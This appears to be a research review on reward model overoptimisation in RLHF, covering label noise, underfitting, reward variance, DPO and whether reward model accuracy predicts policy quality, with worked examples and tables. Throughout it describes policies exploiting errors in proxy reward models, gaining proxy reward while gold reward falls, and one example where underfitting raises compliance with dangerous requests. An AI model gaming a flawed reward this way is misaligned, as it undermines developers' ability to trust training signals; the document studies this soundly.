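Training the proxy reward models for four epochs gave the same gold reward as training them for one, while one epoch on four times as many comparisons gave a much higher gold reward. This is only weak evidence that repetition is harmless, because the proxies had barely learned anything. They had not overfitted, since the labels contained no noise to memorise and the validation loss was slightly lower after four epochs than after one.

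Overoptimisation still lowered the gold reward, even though a single pass over noise-free labels gives a reward model little opportunity to overfit. Each proxy stayed fixed while the policy changed, so its log loss on the held-out comparisons stayed the same throughout optimisation, even long after the gold reward peaked. Only comparisons drawn from the changed policy could have shown that the proxy was becoming less reliable.

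Validation loss may still help to predict how much optimisation a reward model can withstand. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* hypothesises that two proxy reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. It compares the loss with the gold reward from best-of-1,000 sampling and reports weak evidence for the hypothesis. Even if the relationship holds for these proxies, which were trained on noise-free labels from one gold model, it may not hold for an overfitted reward model, whose log loss might be high merely because its margins are too wide.

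A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. These results cover only two policy sizes, so they are weak evidence of a general trend.

At a given KL divergence, a policy trained with the KL penalty had a higher proxy reward than one trained without it, but no higher gold reward. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect on gold reward was the same as stopping an unpenalised run early, at that divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings, and they switched the penalty off in their other experiments.

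### What label noise adds

These curves provide a baseline for judging how much worse overoptimisation becomes when a reward model has also memorised noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives the usual account, in which reward models memorise erroneous patterns from noisy labels and the policy then exploits the resulting errors.

*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) directly tests how noisy labels affect the policy. The researchers trained one reward model with 3 billion parameters on clean labels and another after flipping 30% of the labels at random. They then ran PPO against each and scored the responses with a separate gold model. The gold score kept improving with the clean reward model but declined late in training with the noisy one, and the policy trained with the noisy one moved further from its starting point. On helpfulness prompts, the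 policy trained with the clean reward model had a win rate of 74.3%, compared with 48.7% for the other.

The difference is large, but memorisation may be only part of the cause. Flipping 30% of the labels also removes information, so even a reward model that memorised nothing would have learned less from the noisy labels than from the clean ones and given the policy a worse target. To isolate the effect of overfitting, researchers would have to train two reward models on the same noisy labels, stop one when its held-out loss is lowest, let the other continue, and optimise a policy against each. The closest evidence of that kind is Malik and colleagues' finding that training a reward model for several epochs did not inherently harm the policy.

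Other simulations also find that noisy labels hurt. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), mislabelling 15% of the training comparisons lowered the gold reward of every optimisation method tested. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either none or 25% of the labels wrong. With some proxies, the gold reward rose to the familiar peak and then fell. When a proxy was at odds with the gold reward throughout, the best policy was the unoptimised starting one. Combining several reward models can help when labels are noisy, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports a benefit even with 35% of the labels wrong.

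The work on behaviour-supported regularisation also includes a human evaluation, which most of this research lacks. Human judges found that a policy trained with ordinary PPO had improved after 79 steps but was much worse after 158, although its proxy reward rose throughout. The decline is therefore not just an artefact of using one neural network to grade another.

Overfitting can also harm the policy without changing the order of any two responses. Memorisation widens score gaps, and with a KL penalty the optimal policy depends on those gaps divided by β, so doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β. In the earlier example, where one meaningless response gets a score of 8, optimisation at β = 2 raised the policy's average true score from 0.50 to 0.60. If the reward model doubled all of its scores, the average at the same β would be 0.28, because the meaningless response would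 make up most of the output. Held-out accuracy would not change, but the log loss would probably rise.

Wider gaps between scores might help explain why the policy trained on noisy labels in *Two Minds Better Than One* moved further from its starting point, although the experiment doesn't establish this. Stretching the scores makes no difference to best-of-n, which uses only their order. It probably also matters little for PPO without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues expected almost no effect there, because the Adam optimiser adjusts its steps to the scale of the loss.

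### How much optimisation a dataset can support

If the errors come from limited data, a larger dataset should allow more optimisation before the gold reward stops rising. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for this. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. The gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the *KL budget*, the largest KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain. More optimisation can't make up for missing comparisons, and more comparisons don't help a policy that has to stay close to its starting point.

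The theory treats every possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution of gold rewards with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a random share p of these responses suitable. The paper proves that no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The KL part of the proof starts from a policy that ignores the gold reward. By a standard inequality, any policy within the KL budget K gains at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With σ = 1 and K = 8, t is 4 and the gain is at most 2 + 2 = 4. Intuitively, a policy with a KL budget of K can pick roughly the best of e^K responses, and the best of e^K normal draws lies about √(2K) standard deviations above the mean.

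The data part is the earlier argument that a policy can do no better than choose the best of the 2M responses in the dataset. The share p matters because only about 2pM of those responses suit the prompt.

The limit is nearly achievable with a dataset of about √(2M) responses in which every pair is compared once. Responses are ranked by their share of wins, and the policy draws about e^K of those that suit the prompt and picks the highest-ranked one. When K is not the limiting factor, the policy achieves at least 1/√2, or about 71%, of the maximum gain as the dataset grows. Noisy labels don't change the form of the result, because each response takes part in so many comparisons that the errors in its share of wins average out.

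In practice, the KL budget should grow with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would justify 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, or about ten times as many samples in best-of-n sampling.

The theory describes a limit on the gain and predicts no decline beyond it. Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given the labels. Any policy's average proxy reward then equals its average gold reward, so one can't rise while the other falls. This proxy would score a response that had won its only comparison only modestly above average, because a single win is weak evidence. An overfitted reward model can instead give its most extreme scores to the responses with the least evidence. The formula therefore gives the largest gain that M comparisons could support, and optimising an overfitted proxy may achieve much less.

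To test the formula, the researchers used their gold-model simulation, with proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. At various points between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they measured gold rewards on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each. They optimised with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192, and with an exponential tilt that reweighted the same responses. In each case they recorded the highest gold reward at any strength of optimisation, and they fitted four curves to these peaks. The table gives the share of variation that each curve explained (R²) in four of the ten settings.

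| Proxy, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noiseless, tilt | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between √(log M) and log M. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but found no significant difference for the smallest proxy. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The two curves are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) plotted against log M deviates from a straight line by at most about 4% of its range. The R² values of 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract match the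 noiseless settings, but with noisy labels R² fell as low as 94.7%.

In the experiment, the number of prompts and training updates also grew with the number of comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons and each update used 600, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and gave the reward model one update, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and allowed 500 updates. Part of the improvement may therefore come from longer training or more varied prompts. The four-epoch experiment suggests that additional updates alone help little, but it used much smaller datasets and older models.

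The theory describes the experiment less closely than the good fit suggests. In the theory, a comparison gives information only about the responses it contains. The experiment tests the proxies on new prompts with newly generated responses, so they can succeed only by generalising to unfamiliar text. The share p is meant to represent this generalisation in a simplified way, but nobody measured it. The gold rewards were also not quite normally distributed for the four prompts the researchers examined.

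Aouad and colleagues used labels from a model and trained no policy, leaving human preferences and policy training to future work. Best-of-n and tilting can only choose among responses that the starting policy already produces, whereas reinforcement learning can move to responses that would be extremely unlikely to appear among 8,192 samples. The formula describes the peak of each curve, not how quickly the gold reward falls beyond it.

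### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation shows much the same curve, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested this method and two variants by training policies with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. The formula of Gao and colleagues for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well, though a quadratic in √KL did about as well. The smallest policy deteriorated soonest. With a weak KL constraint, policies performed best about a quarter of the way through the first epoch. They got worse before they had trained on any comparison twice, so repeated training on the same labels can't explain the decline. The paper suggests that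 it happens because the comparisons constrain the policy too little. Suppose one annotator prefers response A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The loss is lowest whenever the probabilities of A and B have changed by the same factor. If all three responses start out equally likely, a policy that produces C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each fits the data as well as one that produces A and B 50% each and never produces C. In a small artificial task, all three methods did shift probability towards sequences that were absent from the data.

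## How does an underfitted reward model harm the policy?

An underfitted reward model gives nearly the same score to responses that annotators would reliably tell apart. The policy may then barely improve, or improve only in the crude respects that the reward model did learn. The policy may also never learn something important, such as avoiding harmful content, because few of the comparisons concerned it.

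### Small gaps and slow training

With a KL coefficient β of 0.5, a score gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the better response by e⁴, or about 55, while a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by only about 1.2.

Small gaps between scores also slow training. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO sample several responses, then make each one more or less likely in proportion to how far its score is above or below the average. If all the scores are equal, the expected update is zero. For a policy with one adjustable parameter per response, two equally likely responses and no KL penalty, training takes 20 times as long to separate the responses when their scores differ by 0.1 as when they differ by 2.

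Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation with the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over responses that the current policy π produces for a prompt x:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn at random from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, so an accurate reward model can still have arbitrarily small variance. Responses that the policy almost never produces add almost nothing to the variance, even if their scores are extreme.

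Their main theorem gives a minimum for the training time t that the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount:

$$t \;\geq\; \frac{C}{L^2 J^2} \cdot \big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

Here the average is over the training prompts under the starting policy, L is the maximum response length, and J measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. C depends on the size of the improvement and on the KL coefficient. The bound applies to both the proxy reward and the gold reward. The proof must also show that the higher derivatives shrink, because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly.

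In the example with two responses, the variance is 0.0025 for the small gap and 1 for the large one. The 400-fold smaller variance raises the theorem's minimum time by a factor of 7.4. For policies with one parameter per response, Razin and colleagues prove a stronger bound, in which the variance is raised to the power −1/2. This bound gives the factor of 20 in the example.

The theorem is more useful for showing a trend than for predicting training times. C is at most 1/8, so C/L² is less than one two-millionth for responses of up to 512 tokens. The proof also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, proves a related result for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. Without a KL penalty, the expected improvement in the proxy reward is at least proportional to the reward variance.

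Prompts whose responses are hard to tell apart also seem to matter little in direct preference optimisation. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks prompts by how much the predicted preferences vary between pairs of responses. Training on the top 10% gave a win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while the win rate from training on all the prompts peaked at 36.5%. The other 90% evidently added little, though a difference of half a point is too small to show that training on less data is better.

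### Perfect accuracy with slow training

A second theorem by Razin and colleagues shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can be a worse training signal than a very inaccurate one. The accurate model ranks every response correctly, but its scores all lie in a tiny interval, so the policy can take arbitrarily long to improve. The inaccurate model gives one good response a score of 1 and gives all the others scores near zero, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. The policy still improves quickly if it sometimes produces the good response initially.

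The theorem proves only that such reward models exist, and only for policies with one parameter per response. Its general version shows that, at almost every level of accuracy, some reward models improve the policy quickly and others slowly. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer inaccurate reward models.

The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with the public reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. The researchers trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, using gold scores to label the comparisons. They also built a perfectly accurate model with low variance by multiplying the gold reward's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. The table shows three of the five proxies and both versions of the gold reward.

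| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

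Training on the shrunken model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the gold reward, although with longer training the gold reward achieved with a proxy levels off sooner and may fall. Policies trained on accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence.

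Across six reward models (the five proxies and the shrunken one), reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward after one epoch and 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. In four variations of the experiment, which used a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation with the proxy gain was 0.66 to 0.94, but the correlation with the gold gain was only 0.26 to 0.41. Reward variance is a good guide to how fast the policy will raise the proxy reward, but the gain in gold reward also depends on the reward model's accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gold gain better than variance alone in all five experiments, though only slightly in one.

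The way the team built the shrunken model also limits what we can conclude from the slow progress in that run. The policy had almost no incentive to change on half of the prompts, so the run probably resembled training on the gold reward with those prompts missing. This setup represents a reward model with blind spots well, but not one whose score gaps are all slightly too small.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. In another experiment, the researchers trained policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters against four public reward models, the largest of which had 8 billion. The variance was between 0.50 and 0.64 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy that they had fine-tuned themselves, and between 0.26 and 0.34 for Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model. With the 8-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward rose by 0.32 for the first policy and 0.10 for the second.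 A policy that has had more training probably writes more uniform responses and has less room to improve. A reward model that can distinguish an early policy's good and bad answers may therefore be too coarse to do the same for a later policy.

### Low variance is not the same as underfitting

Low reward variance can have causes other than underfitting. If the policy's answers to an easy question are all equally good, even a perfect reward model will score them alike, and the policy has nothing to learn from them. In the table above, the gold reward has a lower variance than any of the trained proxies, although it contains no errors.

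Part of the explanation is that Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. A variance of 0.256 therefore means that about a quarter of the total variation in scores is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, so it provides no signal for favouring one response to a prompt over another.

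An underfitted reward model can give scores with high variance. For example, one that has learned only to reward length will spread its scores widely if the policy's answers vary in length. Of the four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy was also the least accurate on the policies' responses. It produced the largest gain in proxy reward in nearly every case, but never the largest gain in gold reward in the main runs.

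Some of the variance in reward can also be noise. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) considers responses that fall into distinct quality levels, with a random error of up to half a level added to each score. The reward model still ranks every pair of unequal responses correctly. But the scores of two equally good responses differ by more than a tenth of a level 81% of the time, and the policy has an incentive to pursue these meaningless differences.

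### Why rescaling scores does not restore missing distinctions

Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the reward variance by 100. This can fix slow training if the reward model has learned every distinction and only made all the gaps too small, as happens when regularisation is too strong.

Rescaling the rewards can't help with a distinction that the reward model has not learned, because a gap of zero between two scores stays zero. If the model has partly learned the distinction, rescaling magnifies the errors as much as the signal. Suppose a better answer scores 0.05 higher on average, but random errors in the gap have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the better answer scores higher about 60% of the time. Multiplying the scores by 20 raises the average gap to 1 and the standard deviation to 4, and the better answer still scores higher only about 60% of the time.

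Razin and colleagues add that training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses. When the true gradient is close to zero, sampling noise can dominate the estimate, and scaling up the rewards amplifies that noise. In preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change their results.

The Adam optimiser doesn't solve the problem by adjusting step sizes either. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) points out that Adam normalises the gradient of a whole batch. Prompts whose responses all score alike still contribute almost nothing compared with the others in the batch. If a reward model can't distinguish between the responses to some prompts, the policy therefore improves little on those prompts while it improves on others.

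Some algorithms rescale scores separately for each prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 then have the same effect as scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the small differences are noise, GRPO still trains the policy on them as strongly as it would on large differences.

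Two papers on image generation describe this problem. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the result an "illusory advantage". *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) gives examples in which two widely used reward models score different images for the same prompt almost identically, and argues that normalisation leads the policy to pursue every tiny increase in score while the images get worse. The examples don't measure how much of the decline is due to normalisation. If the argument is right, per-prompt rescaling can turn a reward model that would only have stalled training into one that makes the policy worse.

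### Following the coarse distinctions

An underfitted reward model has usually learned something, and the policy improves until it has exhausted what the model learned. In this example, true rewards are again normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, but the reward model can only sort responses into two classes. Best-of-n sampling picks at random among the samples in the better class. The table compares three such models with a perfect one. Accuracy is measured on noise-free pairs, with ties broken by a coin toss.

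| What the reward model can separate | Accuracy | Gold reward, best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% from the rest | 59% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Better half from worse half | 75% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best 10% from the rest | 59% | 0.48 | 1.39 | 1.75 |
| Every response from every other | 100% | 1.03 | 1.77 | 3.24 |

All three coarse models reach a plateau. Once the samples almost always include a response from the better class, more sampling raises neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. In overoptimisation, by contrast, the proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward has peaked.

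The height of the plateau depends on which distinction the reward model has learned. The first and third models have the same accuracy, but at n = 1,000 the third yields nine times as much gold reward. With only four samples, the model that separates the better half of responses from the worse half does best of the three, because four samples often include no response from the top 10%.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes a similar point about policies with a KL penalty, proving that errors in scoring the best responses have by far the largest effect on how much reward a policy gains for a given KL divergence. When a reward model scored those responses inaccurately, the win rate looked acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapsed at a larger one. The reward models in the table treat the best responses as equal instead of ranking them wrongly, so they don't cause a collapse. An underfitted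 reward model may do either. For example, one that has learned length as a substitute for quality will prefer the longest of several excellent answers.

When a reward is coarse, a policy can run out of differences to learn from, as can happen in training on maths problems. The reward there is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a careful derivation earns no more than a lucky guess. *PAPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such rewards with GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt. If the responses are all correct or all wrong, they provide no gradient. The share of samples with no gradient rose from about 40% to 69% during training, while accuracy levelled off. This reward came from an answer checker and was coarse by design, so the case is only analogous to an underfitted reward model.

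### Losing rare but important distinctions

Log loss weights a distinction by how often it occurs in the comparisons, regardless of how much harm comes from missing it. Suppose that 1% of comparisons are between a harmful response and a safe one, with a true reward gap of 3 in favour of the safe one. The other 99% concern ordinary quality, with a true reward gap of 1. One reward model learns both kinds of preference, while another learns only the preferences about ordinary quality and does no better than chance on the harmful pairs.

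| | Learns both | Misses harm |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all comparisons | 73.3% | 72.9% |
| Log loss on all comparisons | 0.578 | 0.583 |
| Accuracy on harmful pairs | 95% | 50% |

A test set of 2,000 comparisons would contain about 20 harmful pairs. The reward model's accuracy on the whole set has a standard error of 1 percentage point, so a drop of 0.45 points would be too small to detect.

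The effect on the policy is large. If the starting policy complies with a request for dangerous instructions 20% of the time and refuses otherwise, optimisation with β = 0.5 and the correct reward gap of 3 reduces compliance to 0.06%. With a gap of zero, compliance stays at 20% because refusing earns no more reward than complying.

An underfitted reward model can make the policy more likely to comply with dangerous requests, because the preferences that the reward model did learn still apply to them. If ordinary comparisons have taught it to score a detailed answer 1 point above a refusal, the policy complies with dangerous requests 65% of the time after optimisation. A stronger KL penalty would limit the increase but also limit the improvement on ordinary requests.

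*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) argues that the parts of a reward model that handle rare cases receive little training signal, which makes their predictions inconsistent and overconfident. It uses this argument to motivate a proposed method but doesn't measure the effect. No published study seems to isolate underfitting on rare safety comparisons and trace its effect on a policy. Such a study could train reward models of different sizes, or for different lengths of time, on the same comparisons, report their accuracy on the safety pairs separately, and then optimise a policy against each model.

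The closest evidence about policies comes from *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which used film reviews and two groups of simulated annotators. The majority preferred positive reviews and hardly cared about length, while the minority preferred concise reviews and hardly cared about sentiment. A policy trained on one reward model for both groups generated very positive text but did not favour conciseness. The paper also proves a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward model's parameters and those that suit a particular group. The bound increases as the group's share of the population shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

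The two groups did not really disagree, so a single score could have rewarded both qualities, but pooling their labels dilutes the minority's preference. Suppose the minority makes up 20% of annotators, and each group has a reward gap of 2 for the quality it cares about and none for the other. For pairs that differ in only one quality, the pooled labels imply a gap of 1.4 for sentiment and 0.3 for conciseness. At β = 0.5, optimisation multiplies the odds of a positive review by 17 and those of a concise one by only 1.8. Even a reward model that fits the pooled labels perfectly would therefore give only a weak incentive for conciseness. Underfitting may have removed the rest of that incentive, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of pooling.

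A preference that all annotators share is less likely to be diluted. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that if every user prefers safe to unsafe behaviour, a single reward model fitted to unlimited pooled data also scores safe behaviour higher. The researchers also trained a reward model on data in which users with one particular goal contributed ten times as many comparisons as the others. It still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it gave too little reward to behaviour that only the minority wanted. The model learned the preference for safety in this setting because every user shared it, whereas in the example with harmful content only 1% of the comparisons provide any information about safety.

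Experiments with corrupted labels suggest that a small number of comparisons can determine how a reward model handles safety. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the labels on a small share of safety pairs. The reward model's safety score fell substantially, while its score on general chat barely changed. Reversed labels train a model to prefer the unsafe response, which is worse than learning no preference, so the size of the fall does not show how much damage underfitting would do.

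## Does higher accuracy on comparisons give a better policy?

Developers often have several reward models to choose from and lack the resources to train a policy with each. Most choose the one with the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons or on a public benchmark. Measuring accuracy takes one pass over a test set and needs only labels, not gold scores. The choice makes sense if more accurate reward models produce better policies.

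### The case for accuracy

In the simplest model of reward errors, accuracy determines the outcome completely. Suppose again that true rewards are normally distributed and that the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error to each. If it orders a share a of noise-free comparisons correctly, best-of-n sampling achieves this fraction of the gold reward that a perfect reward model would achieve:

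$$\sin\!\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

If the proxy and true rewards are normal variables with correlation ρ, selecting on the proxy reward yields ρ times as much true reward as selecting on the true reward itself. The proxy also orders a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Solving this expression for ρ gives the formula.

| Accuracy on noise-free comparisons | Share of the achievable gold reward |
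|---|---|
| 55% | 16% |
| 65% | 45% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 85% | 89% |
| 95% | 99% |

Higher accuracy always increases gold reward here, but the gains shrink as accuracy rises. Going from 55% to 65% adds almost 30 points, while going from 85% to 95% adds about 10. Even in this favourable case, accuracy is much better for telling bad reward models from decent ones than for telling good ones apart.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that validation loss predicts gold reward, which also supports choosing reward models by how well they fit comparisons. But real errors are not independent of the true reward, and two reward models with the same accuracy can differ in where they make errors and how far apart they space their scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model.

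### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the policy's gold reward. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and optimised a policy against the proxy. They then divided that policy's gain in gold reward by the gain from optimising against the gold model directly.

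The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The paper calls the relationship weak, which seems too pessimistic for 0.75. However, the ten reward models differed mainly in how many wrong labels they had trained on, so they probably ranged from good to bad along a single dimension. Accuracy may predict less about reward models from different developers, which also differ in their training data and starting models. The 90 pairs also overlap heavily, because they come from only ten models.

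The choice of test comparisons changed the correlation:

- Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts. With PPO, even accuracy on maths predicted maths results poorly (0.15), perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects the others.
- For best-of-n, the most informative pairs set a middling response against a poor one. For PPO, they set a very good response against a middling one. PPO moves the policy further, so it depends more on how the reward model orders good responses.
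- Testing on responses from the policy's own starting model did not consistently help. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO.
- Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With a fixed budget for noisy labels, extra responses helped best-of-n a little and PPO hardly at all.

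Calibration predicted policy performance much less well than accuracy did. A standard measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best-of-n results and 0.06 with the PPO results. The weak correlation is unsurprising for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

Wen and colleagues also compared their results with the model of independent normal errors and found outliers. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell however hard they optimised with best-of-n. With another, it fell for nearly all the proxies, although some were about as accurate as proxies for the first gold model. They therefore could not tell from accuracy which proxies would lead to overoptimisation.

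### Do moderately accurate reward models work best?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made a stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reporting that moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, using a dataset with 3,853 training examples. For each of three qualities (relevance, factuality and completeness), they took reward models from different points in training and ran PPO against them, stopping a run if its KL divergence passed a threshold. They then evaluated the policies with three separate reward models.

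| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models used for training | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The judges were at most about a point more accurate than the best reward models, so their verdicts aren't reliable evidence that those models produced worse policies. However, shared errors are unlikely to explain the paradox, because a judge probably has more errors in common with the most accurate reward models, which would lead it to favour the policies trained with them.

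Chance is a better explanation for the moderately accurate reward model's win than harm from high accuracy. The researchers looked for the best result among many combinations of reward model and training length. If ten reward models were equally useful and the judge's scores were noisy, the most accurate one would come first only one time in ten. We should therefore expect a moderately accurate winner if accuracy makes little difference within this range. Showing that high accuracy is harmful would take repeated runs at each level of accuracy and a much better judge.

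The tasks may also have contributed. Accuracy here meant binary classification accuracy on a test set, which is not always the same as accuracy at choosing the better of two responses. None of the factuality models had an accuracy below 64%, even though some had trained for only two steps. This suggests that one label was much more common than the other, and that a reward model could therefore score well by learning little more than which one it was.

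Chen and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting by overly accurate reward models. But they measured accuracy on test data, where high accuracy is evidence against overfitting in the strict sense. If the effect is real, overoptimisation is a more plausible cause. Their other measurements don't consistently support a single mechanism either. The best reward model's rewards varied more than the most accurate one's for relevance and completeness, but less for factuality. With the best reward model, the policy's KL divergence was lower for relevance but higher for completeness and factuality.

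The paper acknowledges that it covers only one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture. Razin and colleagues' theorem about reward variance doesn't rely on a judge, so it is better evidence that a less accurate reward model can sometimes produce a better policy.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed how different errors affect policy-gradient training. In the simplest case the policy has one adjustable parameter for each response y, and the parameter changes at the rate

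$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) its score and V the policy's average score. Of two responses with the same above-average score, training therefore reinforces the likelier one faster.

An error is *benign* if it hardly changes the outcome of training. Suppose the average score is 0 and the reward model gives a bad response −0.4 when it should get −0.9. Training makes the response less likely with either score. The error would matter if the response scored −0.4 were actually the best one.

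The paper also counts errors on very unlikely responses as benign, but its guarantee holds only if the total initial probability of those responses is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. For example, with score errors of up to 1, response features of length 1 and one unit of training time, the misjudged responses must start with a total probability below one in a million to guarantee a policy within 1% of the one trained on the true reward. With two units of training time, the limit is about 4 in 100 billion. The guarantee doesn't cover long training, in which a rare response with a very high score can eventually receive most of the probability.

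*Harmful* errors include a bad response that scores higher than the best one. A bad response that scores below the best one but above the average can also do harm if it is likely under the policy, because the policy moves towards it first and may stay there for a long time.

An error is *beneficial* if it speeds up the improvement in gold reward. This can happen when the reward model underrates a mediocre response that the policy is likely to produce. One of the paper's experiments has one best response, one mediocre response and three bad ones. The proxy gives the mediocre response the same score as the bad ones, −1 instead of 0.8, and is otherwise correct. The table shows how fast each response's parameter initially changes.

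| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Rate with the true reward | Rate with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each of three bad ones | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true reward, the mediocre response's parameter grows eight times as fast as the best one's, because the policy produces it ten times as often. The probability of the best response therefore falls at first. By time 20 it is below 1%, and the mediocre response makes up about 96% of the output. The two responses differ by only 0.2 in reward, and the policy almost never produces the better one, so the policy then improves extremely slowly. The best response reaches a probability of 90% at about time 15 with the proxy, but takes more than a thousand times as long to do so with the true reward.

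Of the seven pairs of responses with different true rewards, the proxy orders only four correctly and ties the other three. Its advantage over the true reward doesn't appear until the policy has trained for long enough. At time 8, the policy trained on the true reward has an average gold reward of about 0.7, compared with about 0.1 for the one trained on the proxy, so a developer who stopped then would be right to regard the proxy's errors as harmful.

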